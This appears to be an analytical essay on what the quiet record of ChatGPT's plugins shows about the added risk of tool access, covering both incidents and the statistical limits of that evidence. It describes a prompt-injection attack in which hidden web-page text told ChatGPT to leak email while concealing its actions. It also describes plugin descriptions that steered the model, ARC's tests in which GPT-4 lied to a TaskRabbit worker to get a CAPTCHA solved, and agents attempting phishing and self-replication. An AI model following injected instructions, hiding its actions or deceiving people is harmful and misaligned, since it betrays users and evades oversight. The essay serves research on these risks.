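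OpenAI was less responsive than Zapier. On 9 April 2023, Rehberger reported that an attacker could extract data from ChatGPT through the images it displayed, and warned that plugins would allow this to be done remotely. OpenAI replied that the behaviour was a feature and it planned no changes. In September, Rehberger sent the company a draft describing more advanced versions of the attack and got only an automated reply, according to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

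Rehberger did not identify any victims, but his work shows that at least one prompt injection attack still succeeded with the safeguards on. That information was missing from OpenAI's account of its testing before launch.

### The plugin store

These were a handful of plugins, picked because they looked like promising targets. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, studied the plugin store more systematically. They listed ways plugins, users and the ChatGPT platform could attack one another, based partly on past problems with phones, websites and smart-home devices. They then examined by hand the published descriptions of the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, and of a few later ones. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed and tested it.

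The table shows how many plugins they found capable of the main kinds of risky behaviour. One plugin can appear in several rows, so adding up the numbers could count it more than once.

| What an attacker could do through the plugin | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for example with misleading recommendations | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
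| Capture all of a user's questions on some topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's computer | 2 |

Iqbal and colleagues counted every plugin that could do what the table describes, whether or not its developer meant any harm, so these figures don't show how many developers did. The two plugins in the last row helped people manage their servers. One asked for the user's password or private key, and the other asked the user to add it to the list of those allowed in. A customer may want to give a plugin that access, but the result would be disastrous if the developer were dishonest or got hacked.

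Other cases look more like pushy marketing. Expedia's plugin description told ChatGPT, partly in capitals, to use it for any travel question. ChatGPT complied even when the researchers had also enabled two rival travel plugins. Another plugin, which helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, told ChatGPT always to reply in English. When the researchers wrote in Urdu with that plugin enabled but not in use, ChatGPT replied in English. The developer probably just wanted English product descriptions, but a dishonest developer could have put worse instructions into the session the same way.

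OpenAI told the researchers that these issues did not pose a security risk to its platform. The researchers disagreed, and said the issues also put users and other plugins at risk. At least one plugin maker told them it had already reported its plugin's problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

Iqbal and colleagues found no victims either, but their method could hardly have found any. They read plugin descriptions and held their own test conversations, which would not have shown whether a plugin's owner was secretly selling users' data.

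Salt Security (2024), a company that sells protection for APIs, found problems in how people logged in. A flaw in ChatGPT's installation process could let an attacker install a malicious plugin on someone's account and receive what that person typed. PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins, did not properly check who was asking for access. An attacker could pose as another user of a plugin built with it and, in one case, reach that user's GitHub account. SC Media reported that the victim of this attack did not have to click anything. Attackers could also trick several other plugins into sending a user's login code to the wrong place.

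Salt said that OpenAI and the developers fixed all the flaws quickly and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them. It did not say who had looked for such evidence, or how. According to TechTarget, Salt's researchers found the installation flaw in June 2023. The company published its findings in March 2024, six days before the store closed. Flaws are normally fixed before they are announced, but most plugin users never had the chance to take this one into account.

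Tool access was a cause in the limited sense that, without plugins, ChatGPT would not have been linked to anyone's GitHub account. But the model itself played almost no part. Websites without AI have the same kind of login flaws, and the flaws here would have been just as dangerous with a much less capable chatbot.

### Paywalls and other minor harm

The clearest harm outside a test was to publishers. Subscribers discovered that ChatGPT's browser would sometimes print the full text of a paywalled article if they asked for it. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (2023) noted that the head of Bing had already said Microsoft's chatbot guarded against this and offered to tell OpenAI to check. OpenAI turned browsing off on 3 July, saying it wanted to "do right by content owners", as quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing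 feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023).

Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles or an estimate of the lost income. The loss was probably small, since only paying subscribers had the browser and OpenAI withdrew it less than two months after the beta began. Tool access was plainly the cause. The browser fetched pages and showed users what was there, as OpenAI had built it to do, so its ban on submitting forms made no difference.

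It is odd that OpenAI withdrew a popular feature for almost three months because of paywalls but did not fix a way of stealing users' data that Rehberger had reported. In its defence, the paywall problem was publicly affecting publishers, who could complain, while Rehberger had a demonstration and no known victim. Still, if companies mostly fix what has already hurt someone, many flaws can remain unfixed while there are no known victims.

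Search chatbots also had smaller failures that involved no attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention some that made factual mistakes and, in one case, cited each other's misinformation. Web access contributed by letting chatbots pick up each other's errors from web pages, though a chatbot without search can still make up its own.

### People who meant harm

Soon after the plugin launch, somebody gave a model with tools the goal of destroying humanity. The program, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, which feeds a language model's output back to it so that it can work through a task without a person prompting each step. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* described it as running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. ChaosGPT could browse the web, save files, run code and consult other copies of the model.

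ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Soviet Tsar Bomba. It then reasoned that it needed more power to get such a weapon, and that the way to gain power was to manipulate people on Twitter without breaking the law. It posted that humanity was destructive and selfish and had to be destroyed to save the planet.

No one was hurt, and it is hard to tell how much of this was meant seriously. ChaosGPT did not use plugins, so the episode is not direct evidence about them. But it illustrates Mowshowitz's argument rather well, since somebody had built ChaosGPT through the API, with no confirmation step and a worse purpose than most plugin users had. It also shows that the calm can't be explained by assuming nobody would be foolish enough to give a model with tools such a goal.

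More capable people were also using OpenAI's models. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated documents, found errors in code and got help with basic programming. The Russian group asked about satellite communications and radar. Three groups produced text that was probably for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

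Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that the Iranian group generated one email that pretended to come from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. One of the Chinese groups used the models much like a search engine, and the model declined to help it with code that might be malicious. Microsoft said its research with OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks" using the models it monitored closely.

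Neither company said whether the phishing messages were sent or fooled anyone, so some people may have been harmed, but there is no sign that tool access was the reason. Neither company mentioned plugins, and a chatbot without tools can translate a paper or draft a dishonest email. OpenAI said the findings matched earlier tests in which GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of other public tools.

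Both companies had an interest in that conclusion, though it also fits the activities they described. The bigger limitation is that they found these users by starting with computers and accounts that Microsoft already associated with known groups. Microsoft passed what it learned to OpenAI. It was tracking more than 300 groups and described a sample of five. A careful attacker whom nobody was tracking would be much less likely to appear in such a report. In May 2024, just after plugins ended, OpenAI published a similar report on political propaganda, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. OpenAI said in it that its services had not brought the propagandists significantly larger audiences.

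### How much did people use the tools?

Low use could explain why hardly anyone came to harm through plugins, but OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people used them or how often.

The best evidence is Sam Altman's remark that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. He made it at a meeting with about 20 developers, a few weeks after plugins reached all subscribers. Raza Habib, who ran the AI company Humanloop and attended the meeting, wrote in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023) that Altman based the remark on plugin usage and made an exception for browsing. Altman thought many developers who believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Habib's post later disappeared, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had asked for its removal.

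This second-hand summary dates from early in the beta and gives no numbers. But Altman had access to the usage figures and little reason to talk down a new product, and other people had the same impression. Willison, in a note titled *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, wrote that he used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not found a third-party plugin he kept using. Rickard, in a piece with the same title, suggested that GPT-4 often picked the wrong plugin or failed to carry out several calls in a row. If so, plugins were unpopular partly because the model was not very good at using them, which would also have hindered attackers.

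The plugin store grew from 268 plugins in early June to 943 by 29 August, according to the tracking site *Number of ChatGPT Plugins (2023)*. OpenAI gave the total as a little more than 1,000 in its notice closing the beta, well below the "thousands" that Gizmodo reported. These counts don't measure use, since a plugin in the store may have no users at all. After 6 November, OpenAI no longer showed plugins on ChatGPT's home screen, so people probably used them even less in the last few months of the record than in the summer.

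The larger numbers from that time measure other things. ITPro's *OpenAI talks a big game with its GPT Store* reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, but most of them did not pay and so had no plugins. It also reported about two million developers using the API, many of whom presumably never connected a model to anything risky. Axios' *OpenAI debuts its GPT Store for custom chatbots* (2024) reported that customers had built three million GPTs, which replaced plugins, by January 2024, but it did not report how many called an outside service.

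The worst attacks also needed an unusual combination of tools. Rehberger's attack worked only on someone who had connected their email, had a web-reading plugin on in the same conversation, and asked ChatGPT to read a page the attacker had prepared. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the two million or so Plus subscribers used third-party plugins in a given month, and that one in 50 of those had both an email plugin and a web-reading plugin on together. That makes 4,000 people. An ordinary phishing email can go to millions, so a criminal looking for easy money had little reason to use this attack instead, though a spy targeting a particular journalist might have found it worthwhile.

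Browsing and the code interpreter were evidently more popular than third-party plugins, but they were also the tools OpenAI had restricted most, and they could not send messages or place orders. The quiet months are therefore decent evidence about the risk of a restricted browser and a code interpreter without internet access, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a chatbot that can act in people's accounts.

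### Who would have noticed?

Someone whose email leaked through Rehberger's attack might never have found out. The hidden text contained instructions for ChatGPT to keep almost everything it was doing off the screen. Because this was a demonstration, Rehberger had it display one message saying the attack had worked. A thief would leave out that message, and the victim would see only that the chatbot had read a web page, as requested. If someone later misused the information, the victim would have little reason to suspect a plugin.

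The companies involved could see more. A plugin's developer could see the requests reaching its own server, but one caused by an attacker might look much like any other request from ChatGPT. OpenAI could see the most, since it handled both the conversation and the calls to plugins. What the public learned therefore depended on whether OpenAI looked for such attacks and published what it found. It did publish its findings on the hacking groups. But it had classed at least one way of leaking data as a feature, and a company is unlikely to keep a careful count of people misusing something it doesn't consider a fault.

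Independent researchers had good reasons to publish, and they found many weaknesses. But they usually tested on their own accounts and could not see what happened on anyone else's. Journalists mostly reported what the researchers told them.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, depend heavily on those journalists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and uses AI to label them. An "incident" is supposed to involve actual harm, and a "hazard" only a plausible risk of it. One entry, *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024), covers the flaws that Salt found and lists 18 articles, all about the same research. The monitor labelled 11 of the articles as describing an incident, six as describing a hazard, and one as background information.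 It counts the overall entry as an incident.

The monitor's explanation for one article even states that cybercriminals had exploited the flaws to steal data, though Salt had said there was no evidence of that. Anyone who counted incidents from this database would therefore include harm that probably never happened, and would miss any theft that no journalist wrote about, including one that the victim never noticed. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

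Heather Frase's proposed public ledger would have helped reveal harm that people noticed but that never made the news, such as an unwanted purchase or a strange email sent from someone's account. It would have done little to reveal silent leaks, because people can't report leaks they don't know about. If a plugin had emptied thousands of bank accounts or shut down a hospital, somebody would almost certainly have noticed even without the ledger, and investigators would have had good reason to look for the cause.

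## How much can a quiet record show?

About a year passed between the plugin launch and the end of the last plugin conversations, with no known serious harm from ChatGPT's tools. How strongly this supports the view that the tools added little risk depends on how likely such a year would have been if that view were false. If a quiet year was equally likely either way, it isn't evidence for that view.

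People who argue from the absence of disaster often skip this step. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has observed the things that are supposed to lead to an AI catastrophe, and that this demands "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". A Bayesian update revises one's probabilities using the comparison above. But the two works El Louadi was criticising placed the catastrophe somewhere in the following decade, so people who believed them also expected to be alive in November 2025. The absence of early warning signs might still count against those works, if their authors had expected the signs by then.

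### Three hypotheses about tools

Suppose that in March 2023 someone was unsure which of these was true:

- **A:** Tool access adds little risk, however capable the model is.
- **B:** Tool access adds little risk at GPT-4's level and much more at higher levels.
- **C:** Tool access adds serious risk already at GPT-4's level.

Christiano's position was close to A and Habryka's was close to B. The LessWrong commenter who called the launch insane was probably nearest to C. The numbers below are invented to show the method. A quiet record has a 98% chance under A and B, and 50% under C. The first figure is below 100% because something might go badly wrong even if the risk is low.

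| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a quiet record | The two multiplied | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 98% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| B | 50% | 98% | 49.0% | 55.4% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10.0% | 11.3% |

The products add up to 88.4%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. C falls from 20% to about 11%. A and B both rise a little, but their ratio is still 3 to 5, because a quiet year was equally likely under both.

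If A or B is true, the low-added-risk view is right about GPT-4 in 2023. The quiet record raises their combined probability from 80% to 89%, which is some evidence for that view. It gives very little support for connecting every later model to everything, because A gains only about three percentage points, all of them from C's loss. Even if the record had ruled out C completely, A would have reached only 37.5%.

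The result depends heavily on the 50%, as the next table shows (with rounded figures).

| Chance of a quiet record under C | A after | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| 50% | 33% | 55% | 11% |
| 20% | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| 5% | 37% | 62% | 1% |

That first column gives the chance that nobody traced serious harm to the tools, whether or not any occurred. Suppose that under C there was a 62.5% chance of serious harm during the year. If investigators would trace it 80% of the time, the chance of a quiet record is 1 − 0.625 × 0.8, which is 50%. If they would trace it only 20% of the time, the chance is 87.5%, and the probability of C falls only to 18%.

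So the right number varies with the kind of harm. Few people seem to have used third-party plugins much, and a victim of Rehberger's email attack would probably never have noticed it. For silent theft, 90% seems more realistic than 50%. If a hospital had shut down, investigators would have looked hard for the cause, so 50% may be too high for that kind of harm.

### The rule of three

If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, doctors can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming that none of their keyhole operations had led to a death or even a complication.

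The 3 comes from the probability of seeing no events in n independent cases. If each case carries a risk p, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/n, seeing no events would have been less than 5% likely.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but by the rule of three it could still be as high as 3%.

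Suppose people had a million sessions with ChatGPT's tools and none led to serious harm. The rate of serious harm is then probably below three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 harmful sessions in a billion. A billion sessions is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

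The 3,000 is an upper limit, though, so it would be unfair to quote it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions. It recommends starting from what one already knows, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations. If every possible rate is treated as equally likely beforehand, a million clean sessions imply an expected total of about 1,000 harmful ones in the next billion. Another standard starting assumption, which favours very low and very high rates, gives about 500.

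### Why a million sessions are not a million tests

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but ChatGPT sessions shared a model, a login system and often a plugin, so a flaw that endangered one user endangered many. A million sessions can pass without incident before anyone discovers an attack, and a criminal can then use it on thousands of people in a day. The earlier sessions provide almost no evidence about the risk to those people.

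Perhaps each trial should be a month in which a capable criminal gang might have decided to target plugin users. Twelve quiet months are only 12 trials, too few for the shortcut, but the full formula gives an upper limit of about 22% a month. The upper limit for the same year is therefore three in a million per session or about 22% per month, depending on whether sessions or months count as trials.

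The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. Between March 2023 and April 2024, OpenAI moved third-party plugins from what was probably GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the plugin store grew to about 1,000 entries. Attackers had time to read what researchers published. Other changes, such as Zapier's confirmation step, tended to lower the risk. Nobody can say whether the risk rose or fell overall, but a lack of recorded incidents in April 2023 is weak evidence about the risk in March 2024.

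Jones and colleagues found a partial way round the shortage of data by estimating how likely each query was to produce a dangerous reply, even when the reply they got was harmless. A few of the worst queries usually accounted for most of the danger, and the probabilities for these rose predictably as the number of queries grew. Their forecasts of misuse risk across 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were correct to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. OpenAI might have done something similar with plugin sessions. But the method assumes that future queries will resemble those in the sample, so its forecasts leave out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

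A quiet record shows even less about rare catastrophes. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how well a test of 520 prompts, none of which produces a harmful reply, can distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. At 1 in 1,000 the factor is 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 1.003, which is too small to be useful.

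If tool access carried a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill ten million people, it would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, which would be a strong reason to worry. But a quiet year would be 99.99% likely with this risk and certain without it, so observing one is almost no evidence that the risk is absent. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 quiet years to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000, and the technology would probably change long before then.

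Waiting is therefore a poor way to learn about such risks. Kaur also considers a deliberate attack that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If one such attack fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine. If the harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm to shift the odds as much. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that a few skilled people trying to do damage with a connected GPT-4 could have taught OpenAI more than a great many subscribers booking flights. OpenAI employed such people before the launch but published no success rates.

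### Compared with what?

Added risk is the risk with tool access minus the risk without it. The quiet record covers only people who had the tools, so it gives a rough estimate of the risk with access but can't show how much of that risk the tools added.

Nobody is known to have tracked a group of GPT-4 users without tools over the same months. Many subscribers presumably never turned on a plugin, but simply comparing them with plugin users would have been misleading, because people who install plugins in the first few weeks are probably keener and more technical. They might be more careful with suspicious web pages, or less careful about what they connect to their email.

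For a fair comparison, OpenAI could have given the tools to a random half of subscribers and compared outcomes between the two halves. It released most of these features gradually, so it could have chosen at random who had to wait. It does not seem to have published any such comparison. Incident databases can't replace one, because they collect reports of harm but don't count uneventful sessions or record what happened to similar people without the tools.

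The added risk also depends on what would have happened without OpenAI's tool access. If some people would have connected GPT-4 to their email anyway, as Mowshowitz argued, the right comparison is with a world where OpenAI offered only API access and some people built something worse themselves.

Even a good trial could not easily have measured the risk of serious harm. If it had 100,000 people in each half and found no serious harm in either, the true rate in each could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, so the tools might have raised or lowered the risk by nearly that much. A trial would have been more useful for common problems such as leaked messages, unwanted purchases and false answers. The tools may even have reduced false answers, since OpenAI had built WebGPT to make answers more accurate. A trial could have shown whether such benefits outweighed the new opportunities for attackers,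 at least for harms that users noticed.

### A correct forecast and a good decision

Most people who drive home drunk arrive safely, but driving drunk is still a bad decision. Similarly, a forecast that nothing terrible would happen if OpenAI launched plugins could be correct even if launching them was reckless. Whether it was reckless depends on what OpenAI knew in March 2023, how large the possible losses were and what else it could have done.

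People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome once they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

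The students had all the relevant information that the physician had, so they could learn nothing from the death about the quality of the decision. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but all seven showed the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Most thought it was right to take the outcome into account, but the 44 who thought it wasn't, or probably wasn't, also rated the decision higher after a success.

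In another of their experiments, Baron and Hershey had students imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. The classmate chose first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then from an ordinary one. Winning with the unknown deck was a good reason to stay with it, since it probably held plenty of red cards, and losing was a good reason to switch. A classmate who switched after losing had therefore chosen better than one who switched after winning. But the students became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and less willing to let the loser.

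A quiet record can also hide near misses, in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a narrow escape as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

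Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, two groups read the same data about failures, but only one also read a paragraph describing near misses. Across this set of studies, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone could therefore accept the arithmetic about a million sessions and still feel that a quiet year had proved the risk was small. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a follow-up in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Over time, this can become what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance in an organisation.

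It would be circular to assume that 2023 was full of near misses and then use them to show that the risk was high. The login flaws that Salt Security found are a fair candidate for a near miss, because attackers could have found them first. Luck played a part, but the usual safeguards also worked, since security researchers look for such flaws professionally, and Salt reported these to the companies, which fixed them.

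### What the defender can fairly claim

People can accept the research on outcome bias and still learn from outcomes. Baron and Hershey told their students the odds, whereas OpenAI and its critics had no way of knowing the odds of a disaster with plugins. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can properly change people's beliefs about probabilities across a series of similar decisions, as when someone draws cards from a deck with an unknown mix. Tool launches are roughly such a series, at least while the models remain similar.

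The best defense of the low-added-risk view is that events could have refuted it and didn't. OpenAI gave the tools to a large number of strangers, some of them surely careless or criminal, and researchers had already published instructions for attacking similar systems. If plugins had emptied thousands of bank accounts, Mowshowitz's argument would have looked very bad, and nobody would have excused it because the sample was small. The view therefore deserves some credit, and more than a warning that something "could" happen, which is compatible with any outcome.

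The quiet record is strong evidence against common harms, such as frequent theft, but almost no evidence about occasional theft. If 200,000 people used third-party plugins, as guessed earlier, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of a serious theft, there would be 2,400 victims in a year. Even if only one in 100 noticed and made it public, we would expect about 24 known cases, and the chance of hearing of none would be practically zero. If the monthly chance was instead 1 in 100,000, there would be 24 victims. At the same reporting rate, we would expect about a quarter of a known case, and the chance of hearing of none would be 79%.

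Kaur makes the same point about tests, against critics who think clean results are nearly worthless. A test that finds no harm is informative when people had good reason to expect some. If 1% of prompts would produce harm in a dangerous model and 0.5% would in a safer one, 520 prompts with no harmful replies are strong evidence for the safer model. Even one harmful reply would favour the safer model, since the dangerous one should have produced about five.

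The defender can also object to critics who change hypotheses afterwards. B is a respectable view for someone who held it in advance, as Habryka did when he said that the model of the time was not the problem. It is less respectable for someone who was sure in March 2023 that GPT-4 with plugins would do terrible damage, and who said a year later that the danger lay with its successors. B may well be true, but that person should admit to having been wrong about GPT-4.

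## Was GPT-4 too weak to test the worry?

Critics of the launches can accept everything the quiet record shows about GPT-4 and still deny that it bears on what worried them. Their argument, the capability reply, goes roughly like this:

1. The worry was about AI systems that can carry out a harmful plan over many steps, fixing their own mistakes along the way.
2. GPT-4 could not do that, with or without tools.
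3. A system that cannot do something will not do it, however dangerous it would be to give the same tools to a system that can.

GPT-4's quiet record provides very little evidence about the more capable systems that people were worried about, because GPT-4 was too weak to do much harm with the tools it was given.

Long plans are harder for an unreliable model than they may seem. Suppose a plan has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and any mistake makes the plan fail. The plan works with probability qⁿ. At 90% per step, a 20-step plan works 12% of the time and a 100-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, they work 82% and 37% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, but a quiet year with a model that is 90% reliable per step could clearly be a poor guide to one that is 99% reliable.

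Whether the reply works depends mostly on whether GPT-4 really was that weak.

### Tests of self-replication

Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Christiano worked, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model API, could earn more and set up further copies of itself. ARC also tested narrower tasks, including phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding the program's traces.

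ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and found it ineffective. One part of the test looked more alarming. To get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 told a convincing lie, claiming to have poor eyesight. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that ARC's full account of the episode describes heavy human scaffolding, and that the model's complex plans often went off course.

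ARC's test had serious limits, which OpenAI disclosed. ARC had only early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them (train them further) for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement. It announced plugins the same month, without first reporting that ARC had done either.

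ARC's evaluation team, which later became a separate organisation called METR, published a fuller test that year in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The paper, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues including Christiano (2023), defined a danger level called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system reaches it to the extent that it can, without help, make money, spend it on more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

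They built four agents, programs that keep feeding a language model the results of its actions so it can choose the next one. Three ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried the same 12 tasks, and nine of the 48 attempts succeeded. All four agents found a password in a set of files. Some also made a phone call through an online service, looked up a figure on Wikipedia or listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent finished any of the other eight tasks.

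The best agent, which ran on the released GPT-4, failed to phish the Harvard password of a student who had agreed to take part. It researched somebody else with the same name and wrote an email based on that person's interests. It then made an unconvincing login page and got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web-hosting company's sign-up form. The attempt took more than a hundred actions. The researchers had overridden the model's refusals, so refusals don't explain the failure.

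The researchers chose tasks that were easier than ARA, so an agent that fails most of them is very unlikely to be capable of ARA, though one that passes them all might not be capable of it either. They concluded that their agents were "far from capable of ARA" and that casual users of these models were highly unlikely to get close without fine-tuning.

That is good support for the capability reply, but Kinniment and colleagues did not use the versions of GPT-4 that supported plugins, and they thought it plausible that people could build more capable agents with those. Their test, probably the most careful public one of GPT-4's autonomy in 2023, therefore left out the model that OpenAI had connected to Zapier. They also did no fine-tuning, although the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early version, possibly because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful.

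GPT-4 also struggled with more ordinary tasks. *WebArena* (2023) tested agents on 812 tasks in working copies of websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. People completed 78% of the tasks, and a GPT-4 agent completed 14%. Better software around the same model improved its score. In the results that *WebOperator* (2025) collected, GPT-4 scored 15% with one agent design and 35.5% with another, which was still less than half the human score.

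Whether GPT-4 was too weak depended partly on what people had built around it at the time. A determined developer could have made it stronger during the quiet year without OpenAI's help, but could not have brought it near human reliability.

### Minutes against hours

METR has since tried to put old and new models on one scale. It has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the curve is roughly

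P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a human expert needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, and h is the model's time horizon.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. Its estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The table compares that version with some later models. The last row is an estimate METR added in May for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with figures from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

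| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

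Sixteen hours is about 270 times 3.5 minutes, or roughly eight doublings in three years, but the ratio could be anything from about 70 to about 2,000 if one takes the ends of both intervals. METR's set of 228 tasks had only five that take people 16 hours or longer, and METR called its measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful" than those for shorter tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to the same page, METR corrected a mistake in March that had affected its measurements, so the January estimates may have shifted a little.

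The bottom of the scale has problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon falls in the two-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rate can move the estimate by several minutes. That may be why the estimate for the November version of GPT-4 fell by more than half with the new tasks.

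Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting GPT-4's between 1.5 and 8 minutes. None of these corrections brings GPT-4's horizon close to an hour.

The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It isn't how long the model can work alone, a misreading that one of the researchers behind the measure tried to correct in a note that METR (2026) published. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't measure a model's ability to do harm. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a fraudster has to deal with suspicious people and half-broken websites. GPT-4's horizon on that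 kind of work may have been longer or shorter than 3.5 minutes.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and the newest models have improved further. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### "The models weren't ready"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a July 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz that plugins had failed "because the models weren't ready" (transcribed in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, 2026). He said the idea was right, but that the model could handle only about three connections before it started forgetting things, and that its context window held perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

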